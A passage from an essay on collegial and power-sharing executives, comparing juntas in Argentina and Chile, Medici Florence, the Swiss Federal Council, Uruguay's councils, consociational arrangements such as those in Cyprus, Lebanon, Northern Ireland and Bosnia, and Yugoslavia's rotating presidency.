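| Making laws | The president, with a commission of three officers from each service | The junta, by unanimous vote |

Argentina's army was the largest service and supplied all four presidents, but none of them came to dominate the junta. Jorge Videla, the first, gave up command of the army in 1978 and left the presidency in March 1981. His successor, Roberto Viola, lasted until December. Frantz and Ezrow say that junta members overthrew him because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into his cabinet. Viola had already retired from the army command, so he had no troops of his own to protect him. Leopoldo Galtieri, the army commander who replaced him, kept his command while serving as president.

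Argentina's junta, led by Galtieri, invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and lost the war to Britain in June. His fellow generals forced him out within days. The navy and air force then left the junta for some months, and the army alone chose the junta's last president, Reynaldo Bignone, who handed power to an elected government in December 1983.

Argentina's division of posts prevented consolidation, but it did not produce a stable or humane government. Each service ran parts of the repression with little outside control, and the navy operated its own secret detention centre in Buenos Aires. The navy's first junta member, Emilio Massera, used his position to prepare for a political career. In Andeweg's terms, the regime was collegial but fragmented. It broke down when two services walked out in 1982, without ever passing through single rule.

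Chile's junta seems to have given way to single rule. The commanders had at first spoken of rotating the presidency, but in June 1974 they gave executive power to Pinochet alone, and he became President of the Republic that December. He also controlled army promotions, and so the careers of the officers who might have moved against him. Many accounts therefore describe Chile as a personal dictatorship.

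In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros disputes the standard picture of power concentrated in Pinochet, which the book's summary calls "grossly inaccurate". He also disputes the general claim that autocrats can always free themselves from their own rules. He bases his argument on two features of the junta: all four commanders had to agree to laws and constitutional changes, and each kept control of his own service. Pinochet could govern from day to day, but he could not change the rules without the consent of commanders who had their own forces. Barros covers both the end of rotation and the limits that remained, so he does not deny that Pinochet gained power.

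The junta's hardest test before 1988 came in July 1978, when Pinochet and the other two commanders dismissed Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander, who had often opposed Pinochet and wanted an earlier return to civilian rule. Most of the air force's generals left with him. The unanimity rule did not protect Leigh once the other three agreed to act against him. But his seat and command of the air force went to another air force general, Fernando Matthei, who later opposed Pinochet too. Similarly, when Cleomenes I of Sparta removed his fellow king Demaratus, he did not gain the second throne.

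The 1980 constitution also came out of disagreement inside the junta. *Constitutionalization without Transition* (Barros, 2009) traces it to constitutional acts that the commanders issued in 1976, largely to quiet foreign critics, and that started a sharp internal argument about how long the military should rule. The eventual constitution gave Pinochet eight more years as president from 1981. In 1988 the four commanders would name a candidate for the next term, and voters would accept or reject him. Meanwhile the junta continued to make laws by unanimous vote, with another general in the army's seat.

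The commanders named Pinochet as their candidate, and on 5 October 1988 about 55 percent of voters rejected him. Matthei publicly acknowledged the defeat that night, before the government did. Matthei later said that Pinochet had asked the commanders for emergency powers and they had refused. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990 but commanded the army until 1998. The foreword to Barros's book stresses how strange it was that a brutal dictatorship left power according to rules it had set nine years earlier.

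The commanders' refusal to back Pinochet is good evidence against calling Chile a completed case of consolidation, since he could probably have stayed in power if he had been the only person who mattered. It is weaker evidence that the unanimity rule itself made the difference. By then, millions of Chileans had voted, opposition parties had made their own count, and foreign governments were watching. If the count had been secret, the commanders might have stood by him regardless of the junta's rules.

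The unanimity rule let any one of Pinochet's colleagues block an increase in his power, but it also let him block any reduction. Once they had given him the presidency in 1974, they could not restore rotation without the army's vote, which he held as its commander.

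## Elected colleges in Florence, Switzerland and Uruguay

Chile's commanders kept their seats because they commanded troops, and voters could not remove them. Members of the governing councils of Florence, Switzerland and Uruguay were chosen by election or lottery and could lose their seats without a fight. This made it harder for one member to overpower the rest, but anyone who controlled the choice of members could control the college without joining it.

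### How the Medici controlled a lottery

By the middle of the fourteenth century, a body called the Signoria governed the Republic of Florence. It had eight priors and a chairman, the standard-bearer of justice, and all nine left office after two months. They lived together in the town hall during their term, and at least six of them had to agree before the Signoria could act.

Florence filled these seats by lot. Every few years a large committee voted on which guild members were fit for office and put the names of those who passed into bags. Every two months officials drew names from the bags, passing over anyone who owed taxes and anyone who had served recently or had a close relative who had. Nobody could bribe or threaten the next Signoria because nobody knew who would be in it, and a prior had no time to build a following in a two-month term.

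In September 1433 a Signoria hostile to Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a rich banking family, arrested him, and he went into exile. His enemies failed to remove his supporters' names from the bags used to draw each new Signoria. A year later the draw produced a Signoria that favoured Cosimo, and it called him home.

Cosimo's party avoided that mistake. An emergency commission let the few officials in charge of the bags choose which names went into them before each draw. They put in only a handful of trusted names for each seat, so the lottery continued but could no longer produce a surprise. Cosimo served as standard-bearer only three times, for six months in all. His grandson Lorenzo never did, because the minimum age was 45 and he died at 43.

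This was de facto single rule, though less secure than it looks in hindsight. The Medici depended on allies who disliked the hand-picking and several times pressed for a real lottery. They got one in 1465, the year after Cosimo died, and some of the family's leading allies then tried to break the power of his son Piero. Piero brought in troops, and in September 1466 a public meeting under armed guard restored the hand-picking. Until then, Medici rule had resembled what Svolik calls a contested autocracy. In 1480 Lorenzo's supporters set up and dominated a Council of Seventy, which took over the choice of the Signoria.

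The Medici lost power in 1494, when Lorenzo's son surrendered fortresses to an invading French king. Wars and diplomacy were hard to conduct under the revived republic because its government changed every two months, and in 1502 it made one man standard-bearer for life. Spanish troops brought the Medici back in 1512. The family lost the city once more and regained it after a siege. In 1532 it abolished the Signoria, establishing sole rule in law almost a century after Cosimo had gained control.

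Short terms kept the priors from becoming dangerous, but also from gaining the competence to defend the republic. Because all the priors were replaced six times a year, the government depended on the Medici and their friends for continuity.

San Marino has rotated its leaders almost as quickly since the 1240s. Its parliament chooses two Captains Regent every six months, neither can serve again for three years, and citizens can file complaints about their conduct when they leave. But a separate cabinet does most of the governing and the country has only about 34,000 people, so the office has probably lasted partly because, like the Spartan kingship, it offers little worth seizing.

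### How the Swiss Federal Council works

Switzerland's parliament elects the executive, and it is too large and divided for one family to control. After each parliamentary election, the 246 members of both chambers meet and fill the seven seats of the Federal Council one at a time, by secret ballot. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. No party has come close to a majority in recent decades, so every councillor needs votes from rival parties.

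Parliament cannot remove councillors by a vote of no confidence during their four-year term, and councillors cannot dissolve parliament. Lijphart compared 36 democracies and found no other that combined a collegial executive chosen by parliament with this independence from it. According to the political scientist Steffen Ganghof, quoted in *Tyranny of the One* (Claus 2024), the independence matters because no majority has to keep the government in office, so parties can form one coalition on pensions and another on Europe. The council can stay in office even after losing a vote on an important bill.

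Each councillor heads a department, but the seven decide important matters together, by majority if they cannot agree. They deliberate in private, and outvoted members are expected to defend the decision in public. One member holds the title of president each year (Guy Parmelin in 2026). The president chairs the meetings, breaks ties and represents the country abroad, but cannot give the others orders or hold the post again the following year.

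A custom known as the magic formula divides the seats among the largest parties. From 1959 three parties had two seats each and the People's Party had one. In 2003 the People's Party, by then the largest, took a seat from the Christian Democrats. The formula adjusts slowly to election results. In the 2023 election the Liberals and the Centre each won about 14 percent of the vote, yet the Liberals still have two seats and the Centre has one. The Greens won almost 10 percent and have none.

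Even a Swiss councillor who won over all six colleagues would control less than most prime ministers do, because others hold much of the power, as they did under the Roman consuls. The 26 cantons run their own police and schools and raise much of their own tax. Any 50,000 citizens can force a popular vote on a new law, and a constitutional amendment needs a majority of both the voters and the cantons.

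### Refusals to re-elect and wartime powers

About 120 people have served on the Federal Council since 1848, and parliament has refused to re-elect four of them. It voted out Ulrich Ochsenbein in 1854 and Jean-Jacques Challet-Venel in 1872, and then nobody until 2003, when Ruth Metzler lost her seat to Christoph Blocher. Blocher was a billionaire who had built the People's Party into the country's largest by campaigning against immigration and closer ties with Europe.

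Blocher had four years of friction with his colleagues, and in 2007, at the end of his only term, parliament replaced him with Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, a member of his own party whom the party had not nominated. The People's Party declared itself in opposition, but it had no way to bring down the government. A year later it nominated Blocher and Ueli Maurer for a vacancy, and parliament chose Maurer.

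Claus calls this a stress test that the Swiss system passed. An outside enforcer removed one member without damaging the college, and Blocher's colleagues did not have to act against him and did not inherit his power. But a member with armed followers would have been a harder test. There is little sign that Blocher wanted to become a dictator, and he accepted the result.

In both world wars, parliament gave the Federal Council sweeping emergency powers. On 30 August 1939 it also elected a general, Henri Guisan, to command the army, so the seven men who could rule by decree did not directly command the troops. In June 1940, after the fall of France, that year's president, Marcel Pilet-Golaz, gave a radio address that many listeners took as a call to adapt to a German-controlled Europe. His presidency ended with the year, as scheduled, and he resigned from the council in 1944 after a foreign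 policy failure.

Collective emergency rule did not turn into single rule in Switzerland, but the seven-member council was slow to give its powers back, which suggests that a group can also grow used to governing without consent. In September 1949, four years after the war, voters approved an initiative that restored their right to vote on urgent laws. The government had opposed the initiative, which passed with only 50.7 percent of the vote.

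### Is the council too slow?

Switzerland's seven-member Federal Council can act quickly when it must. Over one weekend in March 2023, it used emergency powers to arrange for the bank UBS to take over its failing rival, Credit Suisse. But in October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the financial regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out about 16.5 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds during the rescue. The regulator appealed the ruling.

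Foreign affairs are harder for a college with a new president every year. On 31 July 2025 Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister and that year's president, telephoned Donald Trump about trade. The next day the United States announced a tariff of 39 percent on Swiss goods, compared with 15 percent for the European Union. In November the two governments agreed to lower it to 15 percent. In January 2026, when Keller-Sutter was no longer president, Trump told an audience in Davos that he had raised the rate because her manner on the call had annoyed him. Many Swiss thought their government had misjudged him. But Brazil and India, each with one prominent leader, had faced tariffs of 50 percent, so the case is weak evidence about how colleges handle foreign affairs.

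Relations with the European Union are a better example of delay. Switzerland began negotiating a general framework in 2014, and the council abandoned the talks in 2021. New talks ended in December 2024, but voters had still not decided on the result by the autumn of 2026. The council hesitated for years over a deal that divided its members' parties, but it also knew that any agreement would probably have to pass a referendum, as it would have under a single president.

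Claus replies that Swiss government is not especially slow by international standards. One of the comparisons he cites, however, measured trust in government rather than speed, ranking Switzerland fifth against the fifteen EU members of 1999. He also points to the Jura, where separatist agitation led to a new canton and villages could choose which canton to join. This method worked, but slowly, as the town of Moutier changed cantons on 1 January 2026, 47 years after the canton of Jura was created.

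### Uruguay's divided executive, 1919–1933

In 1913 Uruguay's president, José Batlle y Ordóñez, who had studied Swiss government on his travels, proposed replacing his own office with a council of nine. Chasquetti, in *Tres experimentos constitucionales*, quotes him as arguing that chance might at any time give the country a president with bad intentions, and that the 1830 constitution gave such a man enough power to destroy its institutions. The opposition National Party suspected a trick, because only a few seats would change hands at a time and it would have had to win at least four elections in a row to gain a majority.

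Batlle's opponents won the election for a constitutional convention in 1916, the first vote with a secret ballot, but his allies won the parliamentary election a few months later under the old rules. Neither side could defeat the other, so they split the executive. A president kept the armed forces, the police and foreign affairs. A National Council of Administration, with nine elected members, ran education, industry, public works and most other domestic business. Every two years voters filled three of the nine seats, two going to the leading party and one to the runner-up.

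This was only partly a collegial executive, since the council's members were equals but the president stood outside it. It gave the National Party, which had fought a civil war against the government as recently as 1904, a steady share in power. But various elections took place almost every year, and the ruling Colorado Party broke into factions. Former presidents sat on the council and quarrelled there. According to Chasquetti, the arrangement worked best in the 1920s, when the presidents were moderates from small factions.

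Gabriel Terra became president in 1931 and broke with the Batlle followers who had helped elect him. The Depression made political disputes worse. Early in 1933 he proposed a referendum on abolishing the council. Amending the constitution lawfully required two thirds of both chambers in two successive parliaments, and his opponents refused to agree. When parliament rejected the emergency measures he had imposed, he carried out a coup on 31 March 1933. Several Colorado factions and the largest faction of the National Party, led by Luis Alberto de Herrera, supported him.

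Terra's coup consolidated power, but Terra sat outside the council and was the only official who held his powers alone, including command of the army and police. His allies still insisted on a share of power. The constitution of 1934 divided the ministries between the two factions that had backed the coup and gave each half of the Senate.

### The nine-member council, 1952–1967

Uruguay later tried a full college. Batlle's followers had never given up his plan, and in 1951 one of them, President Andrés Martínez Trueba, negotiated it with Herrera, who had opposed the idea for decades. Herrera had concluded that his party could not win the presidency and would do better with guaranteed seats. Some Colorados also wanted to stop Luis Batlle Berres, a popular former president and Batlle's nephew, from returning to office. Voters narrowly approved the change on a very low turnout.

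| | Switzerland since 1848 | Uruguay, 1919–1933 | Uruguay, 1952–1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven | Nine, alongside a president | Nine |
| Who chooses them | Parliament | Voters | Voters, after a first council chosen by parliament |
| Term | Four years | Six years, a third replaced every two years | Four years |
| Party shares | Custom, now among four parties | Two of every three seats to the winner | Six seats to the winner, three to the runner-up |
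| Peacetime control of the army | The council | The president | The council |
| End | Still governing | Presidential coup | Popular vote |

The new council suffered from division, and no member came close to dominating it. When the National Party won in 1958, two factions split its six seats evenly, and after the next election the split was four to two. Meanwhile the economy had stopped growing and prices were rising fast. Chasquetti describes long debates, hard-won majorities and ministers whom an equally divided parliament repeatedly questioned. Decisions on the currency and the budget came late or not at all.

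In 1958 and 1962, voters rejected proposals to restore a single president. By 1966 nearly every faction of both main parties wanted one, and voters agreed. Experiments have found that people may loosen checks on a leader when they blame those checks for deadlock, and Uruguay in 1966 looks like an example. A historian whom Chasquetti quotes thinks the council was the ideal scapegoat for an economic collapse that had other causes. Both explanations can be true, since the council may have handled the crisis badly even if it did not cause it.

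The new constitution gave the president more power than presidents had held before 1952, including the power to submit bills that became law automatically if parliament did not act in time. In 1973 President Juan María Bordaberry dissolved parliament with the army's support, beginning a dictatorship that lasted until 1985. Uruguay had returned to a single president partly to get a government that could cope with a crisis, but it lost its democracy within seven years. However, guerrillas, a failing economy and military coups in neighbouring countries would have threatened a council too.

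### Altman's comparison Uruguay

Historians have often blamed the colleges for weakening Uruguay's democracy. In *Checking Executive Personalism*, Altman (2020) tested that claim by asking how democratic the country would have been under single presidents. He chose Uruguay because it is the only robust democracy to have switched twice between a single president and a college.

His technique, the synthetic control method, builds an artificial comparison country out of real ones. Each country *j* in a pool of countries that did not make the change gets a weight *w*ⱼ of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. An algorithm picks the weights so that the weighted average tracks the country being studied as closely as possible in the years before the change. The estimated effect in a later year *t* is that country's score minus the weighted average, or *Y*ₜ − Σ*w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼₜ.

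Suppose that Uruguay scored 0.50 for democracy before a reform, and that two other countries scored 0.40 and 0.65. A blend of 60 percent of the former and 40 percent of the latter also scores 0.50. If those two countries later rise to 0.50 and 0.70, the blend rises to 0.58. A real Uruguay at 0.60 would then suggest an effect of only 0.02. (A serious application matches many years and several characteristics, not one score.)

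Altman found that the colleges did not affect Uruguay's level of democracy. This is good evidence against the claim that they did serious damage, but it does not support Batlle's hope that they would make democracy safer.

The result depends on the blend being a fair stand-in, so studies of this kind have to show that the result holds when the blend is chosen differently. Garoupa (2025) used the same method to study judicial independence in Venezuela under authoritarian interventions, comparing it with countries that had no radical constitutional change. The estimated collapse in judicial independence was immediate and lasting, and it held up in tests on more than nine million samples of comparison countries. A study of one country can therefore be convincing when the effect is large and sudden, but an effect as gradual as a slightly safer constitution is much harder to detect.

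The Uruguayan constitution that created the first council also introduced the secret ballot and proportional representation, so a rise in democracy after 1919 could have come from those reforms. The change of 1952 is a better test of the council's effect because both reforms were already in place. The coup of 1933 can be counted against the council, whose deadlock with the president helped provoke it, or against the presidency, since the president carried it out, and no choice of weights can settle which is right.

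The average level of democracy is also a poor measure for detecting protection against a rare disaster. Suppose a democracy under one president has a 2 percent chance of being overthrown each year, and a college halves that risk. The democracy would have about a 74 percent chance of surviving fifteen years under a president and about an 86 percent chance under a college. That would be a great achievement, but a single country would usually have the same history either way.

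Results may also depend on which countries adopt colleges. Ortega (2019), in *El Consejo Nacional de Administración de la República Oriental del Uruguay (1919-1933)*, links the idea to a more developed political culture than Uruguay's neighbours had and, by the 1940s, a higher standard of living. Such a country might have done well under most constitutions. In an earlier article, *Collegiate Executives and Direct Democracy in Switzerland and Uruguay* (2008), Altman found that similar institutions produced quite different results in the two countries and warned against expecting them to work the same way elsewhere, a warning that also applies to his own later finding.

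### Hamilton's case for one executive

The best-known argument against colleges is Alexander Hamilton's in Federalist No. 70, published in March 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. Hamilton held that good government needs an energetic executive, and that one person can act with more decision, speed and secrecy than several. Two or more equals will disagree, sometimes only because one of them had no part in making the plan. He thought such disagreement improves laws by slowing a legislature down, but has no benefit in an executive to make up for the harm, above all in war.

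He also argued that a group hides its members' faults, because each can blame the others and the public does not know whom to punish. He rejected the idea that a group is safer for liberty, arguing that several leaders who conspire have more combined influence than any one of them, and that one man is easier to watch. His example was the decemvirs, ten men who according to tradition seized power in early Rome.

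Circumstance as well as argument shaped the decision Hamilton was defending. Claus recounts that everyone at the Philadelphia convention of 1787 expected George Washington to be the first president, which made it awkward to oppose a single presidency in front of him. Edmund Randolph of Virginia wanted three executives and called a single one "the foetus of monarchy". The convention voted for a single executive by seven states to three. Virginia was in the majority only because George Mason, who opposed it, was out of the room.

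Uruguay's experience after 1958 supports Hamilton's fear of disagreement, and Florentines lost patience with two-month governments for similar reasons. The Swiss case suggests that the danger depends on what members gain from a colleague's failure. Swiss parties share the executive whatever happens, whereas Uruguayan factions would soon compete for the same seats. The rescue of Credit Suisse shows that a college can act quickly in an emergency if its members mostly agree. Even the Swiss elect one general in wartime, but this supports single command only in battle.

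Hamilton's stronger argument is about responsibility. Claus answers that parliament held Blocher responsible by declining to re-elect him. But parliament has refused to re-elect a council member only four times in almost 180 years, and because the council deliberates in secret, voters often cannot tell who was behind a bad decision. They can overturn the decision in a referendum, but that corrects the policy without punishing anyone, and a country without referendums would lack this remedy.

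The record mostly contradicts Hamilton on the danger to liberty. People could see what Terra and Bordaberry, both single presidents, were doing, but could not stop them. Florence partly supports him, since the Medici ruled for decades through a committee whose changing membership concealed who was in charge.

### Does single leadership endanger democracies?

Claus (2025), in *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, reverses Hamilton's argument. He claims that having one person at the top steadies tyrannies and endangers democracies for the same reason. Officials obey the law largely because they expect other officials to obey it. A single leader who can hire, fire and spend gives them something else to coordinate on, which a committee does not. Once enough officials expect their careers to depend on pleasing the leader, they will do so even when that means breaking the law, and courts and parliaments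 will keep their formal roles but follow the leader's wishes.

He adds that a contest for one supreme post raises the stakes of elections. Parties come to exist mainly to win that post, and those out of power have reason to want the government to fail. The resulting gridlock makes a strong leader attractive.

The part of the argument about tyrannies draws on studies which find that juntas end sooner than other dictatorships. Claus argues that this is because junta members have no purpose beyond self-interest, so they prey on one another until they either accept elections or submit to one member. Florence partly fits this explanation. The Medici gave the city's factions a single point of reference and held power for sixty years. But their rule then depended on the heir's judgement, and Lorenzo's son lost the city within about two years of succeeding him.

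The evidence for the other half is weaker than it first appears. Claus lists many democracies that leaders have captured from within, among them Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela. But nearly all democracies have one chief executive, so nearly all captures would happen under one even if the number of leaders made no difference. If 98 of 100 democracies had a single leader and all were equally likely to fail, we would expect 98 percent of the failures to occur under single leaders. The useful comparison is between the rates of failure in each group, and the group with colleges is tiny.

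Switzerland's long survival is more than luck, since a democracy with a 2 percent yearly risk of overthrow would have less than a 3 percent chance of lasting the 178 years since 1848. But the United States has kept a single elected president for even longer, and federalism, referendums and proportional representation also protect Switzerland. Claus himself credits proportional representation with stopping one party leader from controlling the council. If so, a seven-member council in a country with two big parties and winner-take-all elections could consist of seven loyal followers of the same person.

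This is roughly what happened in Florence, which had no chief executive but came under the control of a man who managed the list of candidates. Florence was a narrow republic rather than a democracy, but this weakness does not depend on how many people can vote. It undercuts Claus's claim that a plural executive like Switzerland's cannot itself be captured. Claus does recognize the danger, and proposes that courts disqualify candidates who in fact take orders from one party leader.

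A government with friendly judges could use the rule to ban any opposition party with a popular leader, though Claus believes that nobody could turn it against the friends of democracy. By his own account, courts are among the first institutions that a would-be tyrant captures. The judges would then have the power that the keepers of the bags had in Florence.

Uruguay is Claus's strongest example, but it also complicates his argument. Both of its twentieth-century dictatorships began with a single president, and no member of either council took over. But the council of 1952 suffered the kind of gridlock that Claus attributes to having one leader, and voters chose to replace it with a president. A college may be hard for one person to take over and still fail to protect a democracy if it governs so badly that people vote to abolish it.

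## Power-sharing between communities and former enemies

Uruguay's voters could switch parties and vote out the government, but where nearly everybody votes for the party of their own ethnic or religious community, every election can have the same result. The political scientist Donald Horowitz (2014) points out that an ethnic party with a majority can dominate the minorities, seemingly forever. Horowitz had already noted in 1993 that people in such countries also tend to treat exclusion from the government as exclusion from the community. Sisk adds that few voters move between the parties, and that politicians compete by making ever more radical ethnic demands.

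### Lijphart's four elements

Lijphart found his answer in the Netherlands, where he was born. He first called it "the politics of accommodation", the title of his 1968 book, and then switched to "consociational democracy". Wolff and Cordell list the four features of it that he identified in 1977.

- A joint executive, or grand coalition, brings the leaders of all the main communities into government, including those whose votes it does not need.
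- A mutual veto lets each community block decisions that threaten its vital interests.
- Autonomy leaves each community to run its own affairs, such as schools.
- Proportionality gives each community a share of seats and public jobs that roughly matches its size.

Shared cabinets, minority vetoes, autonomy and proportionality depend on one another. A minority with cabinet seats but no veto could lose every vote there. If it could veto everything, the government might never decide anything, so autonomy leaves some of the most divisive subjects to each community. Proportionality settles in advance how to divide jobs and money, so the leaders don't have to bargain over them each time.

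Lijphart also listed conditions that make success more likely. He thought power-sharing worked best with three to five communities, none of them a majority, in a small country with a common foreign threat, some shared national loyalty and a tradition of compromise. He came to consider the absence of a majority and of large economic inequality between communities most important. The first resembles the junta model's requirement that no member outweigh all the others combined. But Lijphart regarded none of his conditions as necessary or sufficient. This makes the theory hard to test, because almost any country where power-sharing failed lacked at least one of them.

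Wolff and Cordell name eight classic examples of power-sharing. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and, so far, Belgium had long periods of stable democracy, while Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia did not. All four successes are in western Europe and all four failures are former British or French territories, so wealth or the age of the state might explain the difference just as well as any feature of their constitutions.

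### Do such rules harden divisions?

Horowitz mainly objects that guaranteed seats reward politicians for speaking only for their own community. Such seats can also shut out people who belong to none of the recognised communities. Bosnia's constitution reserves the presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against two citizens, one Jewish and one Roma, who wanted to stand.

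In *Ethnic Power Sharing* (2014), Horowitz argues that minorities want guarantees while majorities want majority rule. A majority therefore tends to accept power-sharing only while it is weak, and has a reason to abandon it once it recovers. Strong vetoes can also leave a government unable to act or reform itself.

He prefers what he calls a centripetal design, which rewards politicians for seeking votes outside their own group. One method is the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. Suppose two candidates from the largest community have 40 percent each and a minority's candidate has 20 percent. The minority's candidate is eliminated, and the second choices of that candidate's supporters decide the result, so both leading candidates have reason to court them. But where one community's candidate wins more than half of the first choices, nobody needs the minority's support.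 Its record is not encouraging either. Fiji adopted the alternative vote in 1997 and had a coup in 2000.

Lijphart replied that communal parties exist whether or not a constitution recognises them. He accepted that power-sharing might strengthen the communities' organisations at first, but thought that years of successful joint government could build enough trust to make power-sharing unnecessary. The rules also need not name any community. His *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004) recommends proportional elections and rules that require the cabinet to be shared among either ethnic groups or parties. If any party with enough seats is guaranteed a place in the cabinet, voters can decide which divisions matter.

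It is hard to tell whether power-sharing rules harden communal divisions, because countries often adopt them after a war. Ethnicity tends to become more important during armed conflict, as Simonsen (2005) argues, so these countries would probably have communal politics for years under any constitution.

### Arrangements that faded, lasted or broke

The Netherlands best supports Lijphart's reply. Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists had their own schools, unions, newspapers and broadcasters. In 1917 their leaders agreed to state funding for religious schools in return for votes for all men, and also adopted proportional elections. In the 1960s many people stopped going to church and voting as their parents had, and the Catholic party's share of the vote fell from 32 percent in 1963 to 18 percent in 1972. The constitution had never reserved cabinet seats for any community, so the leaders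 could stop sharing power in the old way. Secularisation caused much of this change, though, and it also happened in countries without power-sharing.

Belgium has written rules for sharing power. Since 1970 its cabinet has had to contain equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister. The most important laws on the communities need a majority in each language group as well as two thirds overall. Bargaining is slow, and after the 2010 election the country went 541 days without a full government, though the regions and a caretaker cabinet kept public services going. Belgium's linguistic division has not faded the way the Dutch religious one did, but that may be because people give up a religion more easily than a language.

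The Cypriot constitution of 1960 gave the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president each a veto over defence, security and foreign affairs. Turkish Cypriots were about 18 percent of the population but had 30 percent of cabinet seats and civil service posts. Many Greek Cypriots thought this unfair, and their leaders had accepted the constitution under pressure from Britain, Greece and Turkey, so the case closely fits Horowitz's worry about reluctant majorities.

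Turkish Cypriot deputies soon blocked tax laws because the government was slow to give Turkish Cypriots their share of jobs. The vice-president vetoed plans for a mixed army. On 30 November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments, one of which would have abolished both his own veto and the vice-president's, and fighting began three weeks later. Turkish Cypriot officials left the government. They said they were driven out, while Greek Cypriots said they chose to leave. The result was breakdown rather than single rule, because Makarios kept the recognised government but lost control of the Turkish Cypriot enclaves. The three foreign guarantors did little to save the arrangement, since two of them backed opposite sides. Turkey invaded in 1974, after a coup sponsored by the junta in Athens, and the island is still divided.

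Lebanon's unwritten bargain of 1943 reserved the presidency for a Maronite Christian and the post of prime minister for a Sunni Muslim. By later custom, the speaker of parliament was a Shia. Christians had six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio based on the 1932 census. The Muslim population grew faster, but leaders avoided a new census that would have reopened the bargain. Palestinian armed groups then moved their main base from Jordan to Lebanon, and Lebanese factions built up militias. The civil war that began in April 1975 killed perhaps 150,000 people over fifteen years.

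Lebanon's Taif agreement of 1989 kept power-sharing between Christians and Muslims but changed their shares. It gave them equal numbers of seats in parliament and moved much of the president's power to a cabinet divided equally between them. This arrangement has kept any one leader from taking over, but for more than two years before January 2025 parliament could not agree on a president. Lebanon's experience also suggests that proportionality is hard to maintain because fixed shares go out of date and the people they favour can veto any change.

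### Northern Ireland and Bosnia

Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement followed three decades of violence between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Under the agreement, a first minister and a deputy first minister lead the executive. Despite their titles, they have equal powers and must act jointly. If either resigns, the other also loses office, so neither can gain by forcing the other out.

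The Assembly fills most ministries by formula, though it chooses the justice minister by a separate cross-community vote. The formula divides each party's seats by one more than the number of ministries the party already has, and the party with the highest result chooses the next ministry. A majority therefore cannot exclude a party that is large enough to qualify. After the 2022 election, the four largest parties had 27, 25, 17 and 9 seats. The seven highest results were 27, 25, 17, 13.5, 12.5, 9 and 9, which gave the parties three, two, one and one ministries.

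The drawback is that either of the two leading parties can stop the government by walking out. Britain suspended the institutions four times between 2000 and 2002, the last time for more than four years. Sinn Féin, the main nationalist party, brought down the executive in 2017, and the Democratic Unionists did so in 2022. Between December 1999 and February 2024, when ministers returned, Northern Ireland had no working executive for about two fifths of the time. None of these failures left one party ruling alone, because Britain, which could pass laws for the province and commanded the army, took over or let civil servants carry on.

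Bosnia's presidency dates from the Dayton agreement that ended the war of 1992 to 1995. Its three members rotate the chair every eight months. They are supposed to agree, but two can outvote the third. The outvoted member then has three days to declare that the decision harms a vital interest. A Serb member's objection goes to the assembly of Republika Srpska, the Serb part of the country, which can overturn the decision by a two-thirds vote within ten days. A Bosniak or Croat member's objection goes to their own community's delegates in the parliament of the other part, the Federation.

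The rules on who elects each member are also disputed. According to Refresher's *Voľby v Bosne a Hercegovine sprevádzala historicky nízka účasť, zvíťazili nacionalisti*, only voters in Republika Srpska choose the Serb member, while any voter in the Federation can vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member. Bosniaks outnumber Croats in the Federation, and Croat nationalists long complained that Bosniak votes had put Željko Komšić in the Croat seat. Komšić did not stand in the election of 4 October 2026. Preliminary results in ABC Color's *Los nacionalistas mantienen el poder en Bosnia-Herzegovina, según resultados preliminares* (2026) gave the seat to Darijana Filipović, of the main Croat nationalist party, with 48 percent. The other two members kept their seats, Denis Bećirović with 38 percent and the Serb nationalist Željka Cvijanović with 56 percent. Karabegović (2026) reports in *Predsjedništvo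 BiH dobija novi sastav, prvi put dvije žene* that the three are to hold office for four years.

The deadlock continues. According to news.at's *Nationalisten führen bei Wahlen in Bosnien-Herzegowina*, the dominant ethnic parties have repeatedly blocked decisions of Bosnia's weak central government. Membership talks with the European Union, approved in 2024, had still not begun at the time of the election.

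An international High Representative oversees the peace agreement and since 1997 has claimed the power to impose laws and dismiss officials. High Representatives removed Croat members of the presidency in 2001 and 2005. In 2025 Milorad Dodik lost the presidency of Republika Srpska after a court convicted him of defying the High Representative. But his party won the Serb seat in 2026 and led the count for his old post, and Refresher says he still holds power behind the scenes. Bosnia's rules have prevented anyone from controlling the whole country, but they do little to stop one person from dominating a single community's politics.

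### Yugoslavia's eight-member presidency

Yugoslavia had a collective presidency with one member from each of its six republics and one from each of Serbia's two autonomous provinces, Vojvodina and Kosovo. The head of the Communist party also sat on it until 1988. Josip Broz Tito presided for life. After he died in May 1980, the chair passed to a new member every year in a fixed order. The presidency commanded the army, and five of its eight members had to agree before it could act on most important matters.

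For almost a decade the rotation worked as planned. No member had time to build a following as chair, and each depended on the leaders of their home republic or province. That dependence became the system's main weakness because it let someone outside the presidency control its votes, much as the Medici had controlled Florence's Signoria.

Slobodan Milošević took control of Serbia's Communist party in 1987. Crowds organised by his supporters forced out the leaders of Vojvodina in October 1988 and of Montenegro in January 1989, and his allies replaced them. In March 1989 Serbia cut back Kosovo's self-government. Milošević now had influence over four of the eight votes, those of Serbia, Vojvodina, Kosovo and Montenegro.

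The Serbian bloc's four votes could block any proposal, but it needed a fifth to pass one. The other four members had reasons to withhold that vote. Slovenia and Croatia had elected governments that wanted a much looser union or none, and the members from Bosnia and Macedonia feared what the bloc would do with a fifth vote. If the four had instead voted independently, each with an even chance of agreeing, at least one would have joined the bloc on an average of 15 proposals out of 16. The Communist party, which had settled such disputes before, had fallen apart in January 1990. The republics held free elections that year, but Yugoslavia as a whole never did, so no leader answered to all its voters.

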